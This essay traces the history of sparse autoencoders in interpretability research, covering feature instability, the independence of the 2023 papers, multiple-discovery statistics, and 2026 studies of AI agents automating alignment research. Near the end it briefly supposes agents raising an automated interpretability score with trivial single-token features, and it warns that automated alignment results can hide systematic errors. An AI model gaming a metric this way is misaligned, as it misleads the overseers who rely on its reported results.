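In *Sparse autoencoders trained on the same data learn different features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) compared autoencoders that differed only in their random starting weights. With 131,000 features on one layer of Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta, only about 30% of the features were shared between runs. If the network had one true set of features, the runs should have found the same ones. Autoencoders with the old L1 penalty agreed with one another more than TopK ones did, so the change to TopK, which repaired shrinkage, may have made the dictionaries less stable.

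These figures are consistent with earlier results. About two thirds of Arora's 2,000 atoms recurred in another run, and Huben found that the share of atoms that matched fell as dictionaries grew.

Dictionary size also matters. Bussmann and colleagues report that Leask and colleagues doubled the size of a dictionary and found that only a third of the features in the larger one represented new concepts. The rest represented what the smaller dictionary already covered, but more sparsely. Leask's group also trained small autoencoders on the dictionary directions themselves, as Arora's group had done with its atoms. A feature for Einstein split into directions for scientists, Germany and famous people. I take this as strong evidence that there is no single list of basic features that the method could in principle complete. It leaves open whether dictionaries are useful descriptions at several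 levels of detail.

### Practical tasks

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) tested whether autoencoder features help in practice by comparing classifiers built from a few features with ordinary classifiers trained on the raw activations. The tests used conditions in which the features might be expected to help, such as scarce or mislabelled data. The feature-based classifiers did better on some datasets, but adding them to a set of standard methods did not consistently improve results. The criticism came partly from someone who had worked on the method himself, since Neel Nanda, a co-author, had also worked on the gated and Matryoshka versions.

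*Feature Hedging* (2025) states that sparse autoencoders "consistently underperform supervised baselines" and proposes that this happens because a dictionary too small for all the features mixes those that occur together. In the earlier example of the "female" and "Lily" directions, suppose that half of all female words are "Lily". A dictionary with one feature has an average error of 0.5 if the feature points exactly along "female", but 0.19 if it tilts about 32 degrees towards "Lily". Training reduces the error, so it tilts the feature, which then no longer stands for either property.

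Hedging is a problem in small dictionaries and absorption is a problem in large ones, so choosing a better size cannot avoid both. The inner dictionaries of a Matryoshka autoencoder are small by design, which makes them prone to hedging. *Feature Hedging* also proposes an improved version of this autoencoder.

Work in 2026 has focused on how sparse autoencoders are evaluated. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* compared trained autoencoders with versions whose feature directions or activation patterns stayed random, and the random versions scored nearly as well on interpretability, classification and editing. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) raises the same doubt about the standard tests. *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (2026) proposes a fix for a reliability fault in TopK autoencoders. In October, the survey *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability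 in NLP* (2026) treated recoverability, interpretability and utility as separate questions. The 2023 papers had mostly measured interpretability, in the hope that the other two would follow.

### What defenders answer

Bussmann and colleagues argue that the faults are less fundamental than critics thought. A simple change to the training loss greatly reduced absorption, which had looked like a basic limit of the method, so other problems may also be easier to fix than they seem. Their joint paper reports better results than ordinary autoencoders on classification and on erasing chosen concepts, with slightly worse reconstruction. But it only compares autoencoders with each other, while the critics compared them with methods that don't use autoencoders.

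*From superposition to sparse codes* (Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues, 2025) offers another defence, based on theory. It argues that if networks store features in superposition, compressed sensing gives reason to expect that sparse coding can recover them. Klindt and his co-author Nina Miolane had both worked on the 2023 study in which K-means beat the autoencoder. The argument depends on its premise, and results from artificial data show that an autoencoder can miss features known to be present.

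Tom Henighan of Anthropic offered a more modest defence in April 2024, comparing the superposition hypothesis to the caloric theory, with which physicists once explained heat as a weightless fluid. The caloric theory was wrong, but Sadi Carnot used it to work out the principle that still underlies the theory of heat engines. Henighan thought the superposition hypothesis might well be disproved too, but that work based on it could still produce practical gains in safety.

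## How independent the groups were, and what parallel discoveries can prove

The two teams that published in autumn 2023 knew of each other's work beforehand and had started from the same earlier report. Nearly every other group since 2015 had also read at least one of its predecessors. The groups' citations, acknowledgements and forum comments show who drew on whom.

### Citations and acknowledgements

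| Date | Work | Links to other groups |
|---|---|---|
| 2016, revised 2018 | Arora and colleagues | Name Faruqui and colleagues' sparse coding of word vectors as an inspiration, and cite Olshausen and Field |
| 2016 | Goh's *Decoding The Thought Vector* | Uses the same algorithm as Arora and colleagues. Elhage and colleagues later described it as an extension of Arora's idea |
| 2017 | Subramanian and colleagues | Compare their method with that of Faruqui and colleagues |
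| 2018 | Trifonov and colleagues | Follow Arora and Goh |
| 2019 and 2021 | The Berkeley group's two papers | Olshausen is a co-author of both. The 2021 paper cites the earlier work on word vectors |
| September 2022 | Elhage and colleagues | Cite Arora and Goh, and thank Goh for detailed feedback |
| December 2022 | Conjecture | Responds to Elhage and colleagues, thanks Trenton Bricken for comments and cites his earlier work |
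| May 2023 | Anthropic's research notes | Thank Sharkey's group for comments and use its measure of feature recovery |
| June 2023 | Cunningham and Riggs's first post | Repeats Conjecture's test and mentions that Bricken has repeated it too |
| September 2023 | Cunningham and colleagues | Build on Conjecture's report, with Sharkey as a co-author, and thank Adam Jermyn, a core author of Anthropic's paper |
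| October 2023 | Bricken and colleagues | Credit Conjecture's report, and thank Olshausen and four of the five authors of the September paper |

Bruno Olshausen connects more of this history than anyone else. He helped found sparse coding in 1996, co-wrote both Berkeley papers and gave feedback on Anthropic's.

The two 2023 teams had read different parts of the older literature. Bricken and colleagues cite the word-vector papers of Faruqui's, Arora's and Subramanian's groups, while Cunningham and colleagues cite none of them. Their references range from Olshausen and Field's work on vision to the Berkeley paper on BERT and Conjecture's report. If the word-vector work influenced Cunningham's team, it did so indirectly, through Elhage and colleagues or the Berkeley group.

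### Trenton Bricken's route

Anthropic's team might have arrived at the sparse autoencoder independently. Bricken, who first implemented it there and argued for it, already had a background in sparse coding. He was a doctoral student at Harvard and had been a visiting researcher at the Redwood Center for Theoretical Neuroscience in Berkeley, where he worked with Olshausen. In his 2025 thesis, *Sparse Representations in Artificial and Biological Neural Networks*, he wrote that the method for undoing superposition "builds directly on" research into how the brain represents images.

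Before that, he had reached sparse networks in another way. Bricken, Schaeffer and colleagues (2023), in *Emergence of Sparse Representations from Noise*, found that a network trained on noisy inputs becomes sparse without any penalty on its activity. Olshausen was a co-author. The sparsity arises because of how the ReLU responds to noise. Suppose a hidden unit should output 0 for some image, and noise with a standard deviation of 1 is added to its total input. If the total without noise is 0, the unit's output averages 0.4, which is an error. If the total without noise is −2, the output averages less than 0.01. Training therefore pushes the total input of irrelevant units well below zero, where noise rarely switches them on. In the thesis, Bricken reports that such networks, trained on small photographs, developed edge detectors much like those of 1996.

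Conjecture's group knew this line of work. Their report cites a 2022 paper by Bricken and others on the same finding, probably an early version of the paper on noise. That finding prompted the group to try noisy inputs briefly.

The groups influenced each other. Bricken had also commented on Conjecture's report before Conjecture posted it. A team at Anthropic was already doing similar work by then, so the published report did not prompt its experiments. But it is unclear from the record whether Bricken brought the sparse autoencoder to Anthropic from his own research, from Conjecture's draft, or from both.

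By May 2023, Conjecture's work had clearly influenced Anthropic. Anthropic's team listed its worries about full dictionary learning and wrote that they all pointed towards "the kind of sparse autoencoder setup explored by Sharkey et al.", though the team had not yet adopted that setup.

### Three accounts of the same year

People on all sides gave credit freely, but they placed the starting point differently. In the account by Bricken and colleagues, it is Anthropic's own work on toy models in 2022, which recommended dictionary learning and "motivated a parallel investigation by our colleagues". They add that Sharkey's group deserves credit for focusing on dictionary learning, and especially on the sparse autoencoder, when Anthropic was exploring it as one of several approaches. (They also describe the language model in Conjecture's report as having one layer. It had six.)

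Sharkey put the starting point three months later. Writing under Conjecture's post, he looked back at the report and called the two 2023 papers "parallel works" that had used the method it identified. He took this as partial support for Conjecture's policy of publishing rough results quickly, which had drawn criticism.

Robert Huben, who co-wrote the September paper, agreed with Sharkey. In his comparison of the two papers, he wrote that both teams had followed Conjecture's report, though he did not know how directly it had inspired Anthropic. He believed that both had been pleasantly surprised to find the other doing similar work. Any such surprise must have come well before the autumn, since his co-authors knew of Bricken's replication by June and the teams later read each other's drafts.

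The September and October results can still support each other as evidence, because the teams trained separate autoencoders, with their own code, on different language models and mostly on different layers. How readable Anthropic's features were did not depend on the work of Cunningham's group.

The teams' agreement is weaker evidence where they shared tools. Both used text from the Pile and scored features with versions of an automated method that Steven Bills and colleagues had developed at OpenAI. If this method scores sparse features too highly, it would do so in both papers, and Anthropic's test on a scrambled network gave some reason to suspect that it does. Bills, William Saunders and Daniel Mossing, all OpenAI researchers, also gave advice or feedback to both teams.

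### How many separate origins remain

The two 2023 papers share a single origin. Elhage and colleagues posed the problem and named dictionary learning as a remedy, Conjecture published a simple way to do it, and both 2023 teams had read both publications. Anthropic's work could be considered partly independent because its experiments started before Conjecture's report appeared. But those experiments also grew out of Elhage and colleagues' toy models, and Bricken was in touch with Conjecture.

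Over the whole history, two lines of work took dictionary methods into networks with many layers:

- The line through word vectors ran from Faruqui to Arora to Goh. Elhage and colleagues cited Arora and Goh, so the 2023 papers descend from it.
- The Berkeley line came from the theory of vision and led to the 2021 paper on BERT, which does not cite Goh.

Even these lines of research are not fully separate. The Berkeley group had read the word-vector papers, and both lines used algorithms that go back to the 1990s.

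The repetition that looks most independent got little attention. Subramanian and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder on word vectors in 2017, and Conjecture's group trained one on a transformer's neurons in 2022. The Conjecture report does not mention the earlier network. The group may have known of it, but their surprise that so simple a method worked suggests they did not. These two efforts were five years apart, whereas the two papers that appeared within weeks of each other had a common source.

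### Are inventions inevitable?

One reader of Huben's comparison took the two papers as a sign that the field was in a period of multiple discovery. The reader made the old argument that many teams were racing for easy results, so no single team was critical, and slowing the research down would mean stopping all of them.

*Are Inventions Inevitable?* (Ogburn and Thomas, 1922) lists 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people made independently, including calculus and the discovery of sunspots. Ogburn and Thomas argued that an invention depends on mental ability and on the elements a culture already has. Since able people are always being born, they reasoned, someone will combine those elements once they exist, as the steamboat combined the boat and the steam engine.

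In *Singletons and Multiples in Scientific Discovery* (1961), the sociologist Robert Merton called a discovery made independently by several people a multiple, and one made by a single person or team a singleton. He held that multiples are the normal pattern and that singletons need explaining. He argued that many singletons would have become multiples, but scientists who learn that somebody else has published often drop their own work without publishing it. His definition also covers a scientist who unknowingly repeats a discovery made years earlier. By this definition, the 2023 papers are a doubtful example of a multiple because the teams were not independent. Conjecture's repetition of the 2017 autoencoder is a better example.

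Merton thought his view left room for genius. He read through some 400 of Lord Kelvin's papers and addresses and found 32 discoveries that Kelvin later learned others, 30 people in all, had also made. He concluded that a great scientist does alone what would otherwise take many lesser ones. Someone else would have made each discovery anyway, but probably later. An idea can therefore be bound to appear and still be hard for any one person to have.

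### The chance model

Dean Simonton, a psychologist, asked in *Multiple Discovery and Invention* (1979) whether multiples need either genius or the spirit of the age to explain them. He showed that chance can produce them. Suppose that $n$ groups each have a small probability $p$ of making a particular discovery, independently of one another. The average number of successes is $\mu = np$. Ten groups with a one in ten chance each give $\mu = 1$. When $n$ is large and $p$ is small, the probability of exactly $k$ successes is close to the Poisson formula:

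$$P(k) = \frac{\mu^k e^{-\mu}}{k!}$$

Ideas with no successes never enter the record, so the share of known discoveries that are multiples is

$$\frac{1 - e^{-\mu} - \mu e^{-\mu}}{1 - e^{-\mu}}$$

The numerator is the chance of two or more successes, and the denominator is the chance of at least one.

| Average successes per idea | Never found | Found once | Found more than once | Share of found ideas that are found more than once |
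|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 61% | 30% | 9% | 23% |
| 1 | 37% | 37% | 26% | 42% |
| 3 | 5% | 15% | 80% | 84% |

In the middle row, where ideas average one success each, multiples make up 42% of all discoveries. Yet more than a third of the ideas that could have been found never are. So, contrary to Ogburn and Thomas, multiples do not prove that a discovery was inevitable.

The sizes of known multiples give a rough check on the average. Merton and his colleague Elinor Barber had collected 264 multiples and counted the discoverers of each. In *Little Science, Big Science* (1963), Derek de Solla Price compared their counts with the result of a thousand blindfolded people each reaching for one of a thousand apples. No hands would land on some apples, one on others and several on the rest, an average of one per apple.

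| Number of discoverers | Merton and Barber's cases | Expected by chance with an average of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 179 | 184 |
| 3 | 51 | 61 |
| 4 | 17 | 15 |
| 5 or more | 17 | 4 |

The formula fits small multiples well and large ones poorly, probably in part because it gives every idea the same average, while some ideas attract many groups and have a higher one. Historians may also be more likely to notice and record a discovery with seven claimants than one with two.

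The same formula can be used to check the reader's conclusion that no team was critical. If the groups are independent, the chance that another team would succeed without a given successful team is $1 - e^{-\mu}$. That is 39% when the average $\mu$ is 0.5 and 95% when it is 3. The conclusion holds only if the average is high, and the existence of a second team does not by itself show that it is.

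### When the groups share a prompt

The chance model assumes that each group succeeds or fails independently. The 2023 teams broke this assumption when they responded to the same publications.

A shared prompt can make a rare discovery look almost certain. Suppose an idea can be found only if somebody publishes a particular insight, which has a 20% chance of happening, and that an average of three groups then follow it up successfully. The idea is found only 19% of the time, but when it is found, more than one group finds it 84% of the time, as in the last row of the Poisson table. Someone who saw only the multiples and applied the simple model would put the chance of discovery at 95%, five times the true figure.

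Both teams that published in 2023 were prompted by work from 2022, first that of Elhage and colleagues and then Conjecture's report. Their parallel results are good evidence that the last step was easy once the earlier work existed, but they are not evidence about the earlier work itself. If either team had dropped out, the other would very probably still have published, but without the 2022 work both might have done something else.

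The dates also suggest a common cause. If the method had been available to everyone for ten years, and two teams had each finished at a random time in that decade, the chance of their finishing within a month of each other would be under 2%. If both had to finish in the thirteen months after September 2022, the chance would be about 15%. Random finishing times are a crude assumption, and contact between the teams may have drawn the dates closer. Even so, a near-coincidence is easier to explain if the teams had the same starting point and began at about the same time.

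Contact between groups can also reduce the number of parallel discoveries, as Merton noted, because a group often stops when another gets there first. The 2023 teams had known for months that others were working on the method, but both carried on, and a second result on a new method was still worth having.

### Whether two discoveries are the same

Counting discoverers also requires deciding what they discovered. Historians credited a dozen people with discovering the principle of energy conservation between about 1830 and 1850, but Thomas Kuhn found in *Energy Conservation as an Example of Simultaneous Discovery* (1959) that hardly any two of them had said the same thing. Their statements became versions of one discovery only after physicists knew what the principle was.

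Augustine Brannigan, a sociologist, made this a general objection in *The Social Basis of Scientific Discoveries* (1981). He argued that a discovery is partly a status that other people give to work afterwards. His best-known case is Gregor Mendel, whose 1866 paper reported experiments on hybrid peas. In 1900, several botanists published similar ratios and named Mendel as their forerunner, and he became known as the founder of genetics. Brannigan argued that Mendel had been working on a different problem, the role of hybrids in forming new species. On this view, the multiple discovery was partly created in 1900, when the botanists treated Mendel's work as an earlier version of their own.

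The objection applies directly to sparse dictionaries, because the number of discoverers depends on how one describes the discovery:

| Description of the discovery | Groups that fit it |
|---|---|
| Learned vectors are sparse sums of readable directions | Faruqui and colleagues in 2015 and every later group |
| A transformer's activations are sparse sums of readable directions | The Berkeley group in 2021, Conjecture, Cunningham and colleagues, Bricken and colleagues |
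| A trained sparse autoencoder can find such directions in a transformer | Conjecture tentatively, then Cunningham and colleagues and Bricken and colleagues |
| Most such features in an MLP layer are readable to a person who does not know which are features and which are neurons | Bricken and colleagues alone |

None of these descriptions is wrong. Under the first, the 2023 work was a late repetition of an earlier discovery, and under the last it was a single discovery. People who speak of a parallel discovery usually mean the third, which places the two teams closest to their common source.

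Within months, people were already confusing who had done what first. One reviewer of Conjecture's report apparently described it as a reproduction of Anthropic's results, which were published ten months after the report. When Sharkey pointed out the dates, the reviewer admitted the mistake and thought more highly of the report. Readers can remember a better-known paper instead of an earlier one, even when the later paper credits the earlier work.

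Michaël Bikard measured this kind of later judgement in *Idea Twins* (2020). He treated papers as simultaneous discoveries if they appeared at about the same time and other scientists habitually cited them side by side, in the same brackets. This finds many more cases than historians could collect by hand, but it measures what later scientists regard as the same, which is what Brannigan said a multiple was. The two 2023 papers would probably count as twins, because later work so often cites them together. The method would not detect that the teams had read each other's drafts.

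### Choosing a case because it was a multiple

People ask whether sparse autoencoders were waiting to be found largely because two teams published at nearly the same time. That way of choosing the case changes what the second team can prove. The Poisson formula makes the effect visible:

| Average successes per idea | Chance of exactly two | Chance of exactly two, given at least two |
|---|---|---|
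| 0.5 | 8% | 84% |
| 1 | 18% | 70% |
| 3 | 22% | 28% |

If someone had picked the idea in 2022, before anybody had succeeded, and later counted two successful teams, the middle column would apply. Two successes are about three times as likely with an average of 3 as with an average of 0.5, so the count would be evidence that the idea was easy to find.

If someone picks the idea because at least two teams had it, the last column applies. Exactly two successes are then three times as likely with an average of 0.5 as with an average of 3, because an idea that was very easy to find would usually have had more than two discoverers. The same two papers can therefore favor a higher or a lower average, depending on why someone is looking at them. Neither reading is strong, because both assume independence and both depend on the count of two, which would be higher under the broader descriptions of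 the discovery.

The lists of Ogburn and Thomas and of Merton and Barber contain only multiples, so they cannot show what share of all discoveries are multiples. They also cannot test Merton's claim that multiples are the normal pattern, which he bases on an argument about hidden multiples. The Matryoshka autoencoders of 2024 do not help either. They too attract attention because two groups published at once, and both groups were responding to the same paper on feature absorption.

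The frequency of parallel discoveries is better measured in a sample that wasn't selected for containing them. Warren Hagstrom surveyed academic scientists for *Competition in Science* (1974) and found that more than half said someone else had published their results first at least once in their careers. The survey counts scientists rather than discoveries, and it depends on what they regarded as their own result, but it includes people who were beaten to publication and whose work never appeared in any list of parallel discoveries.

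*Scooped!* (2025), by Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein, uses cleaner evidence of parallel discovery. Biologists who work out the structure of a protein deposit it in a public database, which records the date and usually keeps the structure private for some time. If two teams deposit structures of the same protein before the database releases either one, neither can have copied the other's finished result, and it is clear that they made the same discovery. The teams that came second received about a fifth fewer citations than the winners, a much smaller loss than in a winner-take-all race. The database records still can't rule out a common prompt, such as an earlier paper that drew both teams to the protein.

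Interpretability research has no register of this kind. A fair count of parallel discoveries would start with a list of methods chosen without regard to how many groups had found each one. It would then look for others who had been working independently on the same methods, including those who stopped when someone else published. Such people are hard to find, and the near-coincidence over transcoders is on record only because of one forum comment.

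## Labour, tools or insight: why the method waited until 2023

By the spring of 2021, all the main parts of the method had been published. Goh had argued in 2016 that a short vector can hold many atoms, Subramanian and colleagues had trained a sparse autoencoder on word vectors in 2017, and the Berkeley group had learned a dictionary for BERT. The two papers that made the method popular appeared two and a half years later.

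The delay has two parts, which may have different causes. From 2016 to September 2022, hardly anyone used sparse dictionaries on deep networks. Elhage and colleagues then published *Toy Models of Superposition*. Conjecture's report followed within three months, and the two papers within about thirteen.

### People with a reason to try

Many researchers studied language models in those years, but few had a use for a full list of what a network represents. Most who studied BERT's internals wanted to know whether it encoded some particular property, which they could test with a probe. Goh ended *Decoding The Thought Vector* by saying he hoped he had convinced readers that the approach was worth investigating. The Zürich group is the only one known to have taken it up before 2022.

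Elhage and colleagues wanted a full list of a model's features because it might help to show that the model has no mechanism for deceiving people. Most of those who finished the work in 2023 shared this interest in safety, as did the funders who paid Cunningham and Riggs. The sums were small, so lack of money probably didn't stop anyone in 2018, but nobody with the money had a reason to spend it on this work.

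A shortage of people could also explain the later, shorter delay. In December 2022 Conjecture had a method that worked on artificial data and a list of next steps, but *A small update to the sparse coding interim research report* explains that the group then had little time for the project. Five months later, two outsiders began repeating the experiments and had a paper by September.

### Models and computers

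Researchers have been able to download BERT since 2018 and OpenAI's GPT-2 since 2019. The Berkeley group needed one graphics card for two days, and Cunningham's group needed one for less than an hour per autoencoder. Conjecture and Anthropic studied transformers small enough for each group to train its own.

Nanda trained on 2 billion activations in about 12 hours on one card, so Anthropic's 8 billion would take about two days at the same speed. Anthropic published the features of 90 dictionaries. If each had used that much data, training them all on one card would have taken about six months, and the largest dictionaries would have added to that. A student could have trained one good autoencoder, but could not easily have made the many attempts it took to learn how.

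Scarce computing could also have delayed the method by making early attempts look like failures. Bricken and colleagues found that features became sharper with more data. Someone who trained dictionaries on a few million activations in 2018 might have found, as Conjecture did in 2022, that the dictionaries barely agreed with one another, and given up. But Cunningham's group got readable features from 5 to 50 million activations, so a modest amount of computing could be enough on the residual stream.

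### A diagnosis

The Berkeley group published a working method for a transformer in March 2021, with its code, but little came of it in the next eighteen months. In September 2022, Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic described the problem of superposition without using a dictionary, and several groups were soon working on ways to resolve it. Conjecture opened its report with Anthropic's findings and gave them as its reason for seeking a method. Even the outsider who tried to extend the Berkeley group's BERT paper knew of Anthropic's toy models by then.

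This is the best evidence for any of the explanations, but the two publications also differed in publisher and timing. Anthropic was well known, its interpretability articles had a large following, and more people were working on AI safety in 2022 than in 2021. The Berkeley paper might have drawn more followers if Anthropic had published it.

Goh gave his capacity argument under the heading "Ideas in Sparse Superposition", and Arora and colleagues wrote of senses in linear superposition in the same year. Both used superposition to explain how a vector can hold several meanings. Elhage and colleagues later connected it to neurons that respond to unrelated things, which were already a problem for interpretability researchers.

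A researcher who believes that neurons are the natural units of a network will see a polysemantic neuron as an annoyance to work around. But if the network stores more features than it has neurons, studying neurons more closely cannot solve the problem, and the obvious thing to try is a method that finds more directions than there are dimensions. Principal component analysis, the usual alternative, finds at most one direction per dimension.

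### Doubts about a simple method

Conjecture's researchers were surprised that such a simple autoencoder found the true features. Bricken and colleagues called it "kind of miraculous" that anyone can recover a long sparse vector from a short dense one. Anthropic spent much of the year after September 2022 working on networks trained to be sparse and on classical solvers.

Doubt explains the order in which people tried things, and so perhaps some months of the delay in 2022 and 2023, but not the six years before. Conjecture's test on artificial data took few resources, and anyone who had thought of it could have settled the matter quickly. Researchers could also have consulted published work, including the textbook proof that Conjecture cited and the word-vector autoencoder of 2017.

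The first results on real activations were poor, which gave people better reason to doubt the method. Conjecture also worried about the cost of applying it to the largest models. A group with no interest in safety might well have given up on it at that point.

### Reading thousands of features

A dictionary with thousands of features is of little use as evidence if nobody can tell how many of them make sense. In May 2023, Bills and colleagues at OpenAI published an automated score that relied on GPT-4, which had come out only two months earlier. Cunningham's group was using the score by July, and Anthropic used a version of it in October.

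The score did not exist when Conjecture wrote its report and Anthropic ran its first experiments, so it cannot explain why the work began when it did, though it could explain why the results were persuasive by autumn. Cunningham and colleagues compared five kinds of direction, with 150 of each at each of six layers, or 4,500 in all. At the two minutes Riggs spent on each feature in July, one person would have needed 150 hours, about four working weeks, to get through them. A small team could have done this tedious work in 2019, and Subramanian and colleagues had paid strangers for 5,400 answers in 2017.

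Anthropic relied less on the automated score than Cunningham's group did, because its researchers also rated features by hand. The score turned out to be less reliable than it looked. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* reported that untrained networks scored about as well as trained ones. Automated scoring saved perhaps a month of reading, but it missed weaknesses that a person reading the same features might have noticed, such as how many of them stood for a single token.

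### Having an idea, choosing it and making it work

The five explanations seem to compete partly because "discovering the method" covers three kinds of work. The first is having the idea that a network's activations are sparse sums of interpretable directions and that a dictionary can recover them. The second is choosing to spend months on that idea instead of other projects. The third is making it work, which requires finding the right penalty, enough data and a fix for dead units.

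| Group | The idea | The choice | The execution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goh, 2016 | Many atoms in a short vector | One essay, with questions left to others | Readable atoms for faces and captions |
| Berkeley group, 2021 | One dictionary for all layers of a transformer | One paper on transformers | Readable factors for BERT |
| Elhage and colleagues, 2022 | Dictionary learning as one of three remedies for superposition | Anthropic tried all three | Toy networks only |
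| Conjecture, 2022 | A sparse autoencoder for a transformer's neurons | Little time after December | Good on artificial data, poor on a language model |
| Cunningham and colleagues, 2023 | Conjecture's | A summer's work by several people | Readable features in small open models |
| Bricken and colleagues, 2023 | Their own and Conjecture's | One large, systematic attempt | Readable features that recur in a second network |

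The idea already existed in 2016. Carrying it out on a small model was never very hard, judging by how fast Cunningham's group managed it. The biggest change between 2016 and 2023 was in how much effort researchers chose to give it. Before 2022, the people who had the idea treated it as one interesting project among several, and afterwards whole teams worked on it for months.

After the two 2023 papers were out, Lee Sharkey commented under Conjecture's post that his team's report had probably advanced research on superposition by "0.1 to 4 counterfactual months", which he counted as a win. He was guessing, and he had an interest in the answer, but a small estimate is plausible because a team at Anthropic was already doing similar work when the report appeared. Cunningham and Riggs began by repeating Conjecture's experiment, so their paper would hardly have existed in the same form without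 the report, whereas Anthropic's probably would have, perhaps a few months later.

The forum reader concluded from the two papers that many teams were racing for easy gains and that no single team was critical. That conclusion was therefore roughly right for December 2022 to October 2023. The opposing view is that the step hardest to replace came earlier, when Elhage and colleagues named superposition as the reason neurons are hard to read. Sharkey did not estimate how long the method would have been delayed without that step. If the eighteen quiet months after the BERT paper are any guide, the delay would have been more than four months, and possibly years.

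Still, the idea was not hard to have. Goh had the capacity argument, neurons with several meanings had been known for years, and researchers at other laboratories reproduced the toy experiments with little trouble. Elhage and colleagues thought the question was worth a year of work and presented the answer in a way that convinced others it was worth the effort. That took more judgement than invention, and the evidence from AI systems is most mixed for this kind of work.

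### AI researchers with a score to raise

By 2026, AI agents were doing enough research to give some evidence on whether the method would have come sooner if skilled labour had been nearly free in 2016.

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) used agents running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 to work on ten known faults of small open models, including deception and sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief). Four agents surveyed the literature, then five others worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each of the five proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one graphics card, received a score and shared the result for the others to build on.

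The score measures how much of the possible improvement a method achieves on each benchmark:

$$\text{closed} = \frac{\text{score} - \text{baseline}}{1 - \text{baseline}}$$

A model that goes from 0.6 to 0.8 has closed half the gap to 1.0. The agents had to raise the geometric mean over three to five benchmarks, which is low if the gain on any one of them is small. Gains of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.02 have an ordinary average of 0.34 but a geometric mean of 0.17. The agents never saw one further benchmark, which was used to check that the improvement was general. Their top method beat the untrained model on that benchmark for all ten faults.

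Twenty-eight human researchers, each with a published paper on one of the faults, also proposed methods, together covering seven of the ten. The agents' best method beat the best human one on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favours the agents, because the humans had up to eight hours but could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result is the best of about 150 attempts and so benefits from luck. Chen and colleagues don't treat it as a direct contest. However, the agents did cost less. Five agents working for 48 hours cost about $960 at the paper's rate of $4 an hour, excluding graphics cards, compared with $1,200 for one researcher working for eight hours.

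Parts of the sparse autoencoder story look just like these tasks. Conjecture's artificial data had known features and a numerical measure of how well the autoencoder recovered them. A team of such agents could have searched the penalties and dictionary sizes in a day or two, and would probably have noticed that dividing the penalty by the dictionary size made the results worse. Anthropic's work on dead units also had a measurable goal, which was to increase the number of live features. Of the whole delay, AI labour would most plausibly have removed the months between Conjecture's report and the two papers.

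Although there were many agents, their methods varied little. On sycophancy, 98% of the methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, following an earlier paper, and on power seeking 95% used one family of techniques. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the influence of the dominant literature. In 2020 the most common way to interpret BERT was to train probes, so agents given that task then might well have produced several hundred variations on probing.

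This changed in two further runs, where the agents could pursue a method only if a language model judged it new enough. The winning method's novelty score rose from 39 to 64 for sycophancy and from 42 to 66 for power seeking, while the human ideas scored 36 and 41. In open-ended audits, the unusual method did much better than the usual one on power seeking but worse on sycophancy. A similar rule that rejected probes in 2020 might have led agents to the sparse coding textbooks, but someone would first have had to decide that probes were not enough.

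On these tasks, thirty runs in which agents started from a researcher's idea did about as well as thirty in which they chose their own. But the researchers had already made the important choice for both groups by picking the ten faults and the benchmarks. Chen and colleagues note that agents have nothing to improve against when a fault has no benchmark.

Interpretability had no good measure of success in 2022, and even a year later Bricken and colleagues still lacked a satisfactory number for how well an autoencoder was working. Agents told to raise the automated interpretability score could have done so by finding more features for single words, which autoencoders find even in a scrambled network. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns more generally that on tasks that are hard to supervise, results can look compelling but contain systematic errors that neither the agents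 nor the humans notice. People made a mistake of this sort with the automated scores in 2023, and faster labour would have produced more such mistakes sooner.

### Choosing between proposals

It is hard to test how well someone chooses research projects, because the right answer may take years to emerge. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) uses the opinions of experienced safety researchers instead. A language model wrote research proposals, and researchers scored them from 1 to 5, first alone and then after discussing their disagreements in pairs. An AI model is then tested on 92 pairs of proposals, and has to say which proposal in each pair the researchers preferred. The test includes only pairs on which the researchers felt strongly and the scores differed by at least two points.

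The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers 60% of the time, against an estimated 77% for another human. Random guessing on 92 pairs gives 50%, plus or minus about 5 points, so Fable 5 was barely distinguishable from chance. Baig and colleagues found that nearly all the other models could not be distinguished from chance. Fable 5 did better, at 69%, on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. If those 74 are among the 92, it agreed with the researchers on only about four of the other 18. Baig and colleagues suspect that, when two proposals answer the same question, models give too much weight to how directly each one answers it.

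A reader of the forum version of *TASTE* objected that neither the people nor the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion. Models with more resources might do better, but general ability does not seem to be enough. Baig and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both are among the leaders on general tests of AI agents.

The human figures are more interesting for the history of sparse autoencoders. Agreement between researchers was only 53% before discussion. After discussion it reached 68% when Baig and colleagues counted only strongly held judgements, and 77% when they also required a wide gap in scores. The test therefore leaves out proposals that divide people, as a 2019 proposal to train sparse autoencoders on BERT probably would have. The labels also don't show which proposals would have succeeded, so a model that agreed perfectly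 with the researchers of 2019 would have neglected sparse autoencoders as they did.

The research group Epoch AI tested models on its own daily work, which includes planning research projects. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported that the leading models scored 65% on average against the standard for human staff. A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of six models, including the two that lead Epoch's index of AI capabilities, met the standard Epoch sets for its employees.

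Making sparse autoencoders work also took persistence after early failures. Conjecture's first results on a language model were discouraging, and Anthropic's sparse networks and Nanda's first few autoencoders failed. The agents in Chen's study revised their methods for up to two days, but after every attempt they received a score that showed whether the change had helped. Interpretability researchers had no such score.

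### Predicting what researchers do next

The most direct test would be to give a model only the literature available at some past date and see whether it arrives at later findings. A comment under *LLMs don't have superhuman research taste* proposes taking a model whose training stopped just after researchers published a certain defence for image classifiers, asking it how to break the defence, and comparing its answer with the attack that later worked.

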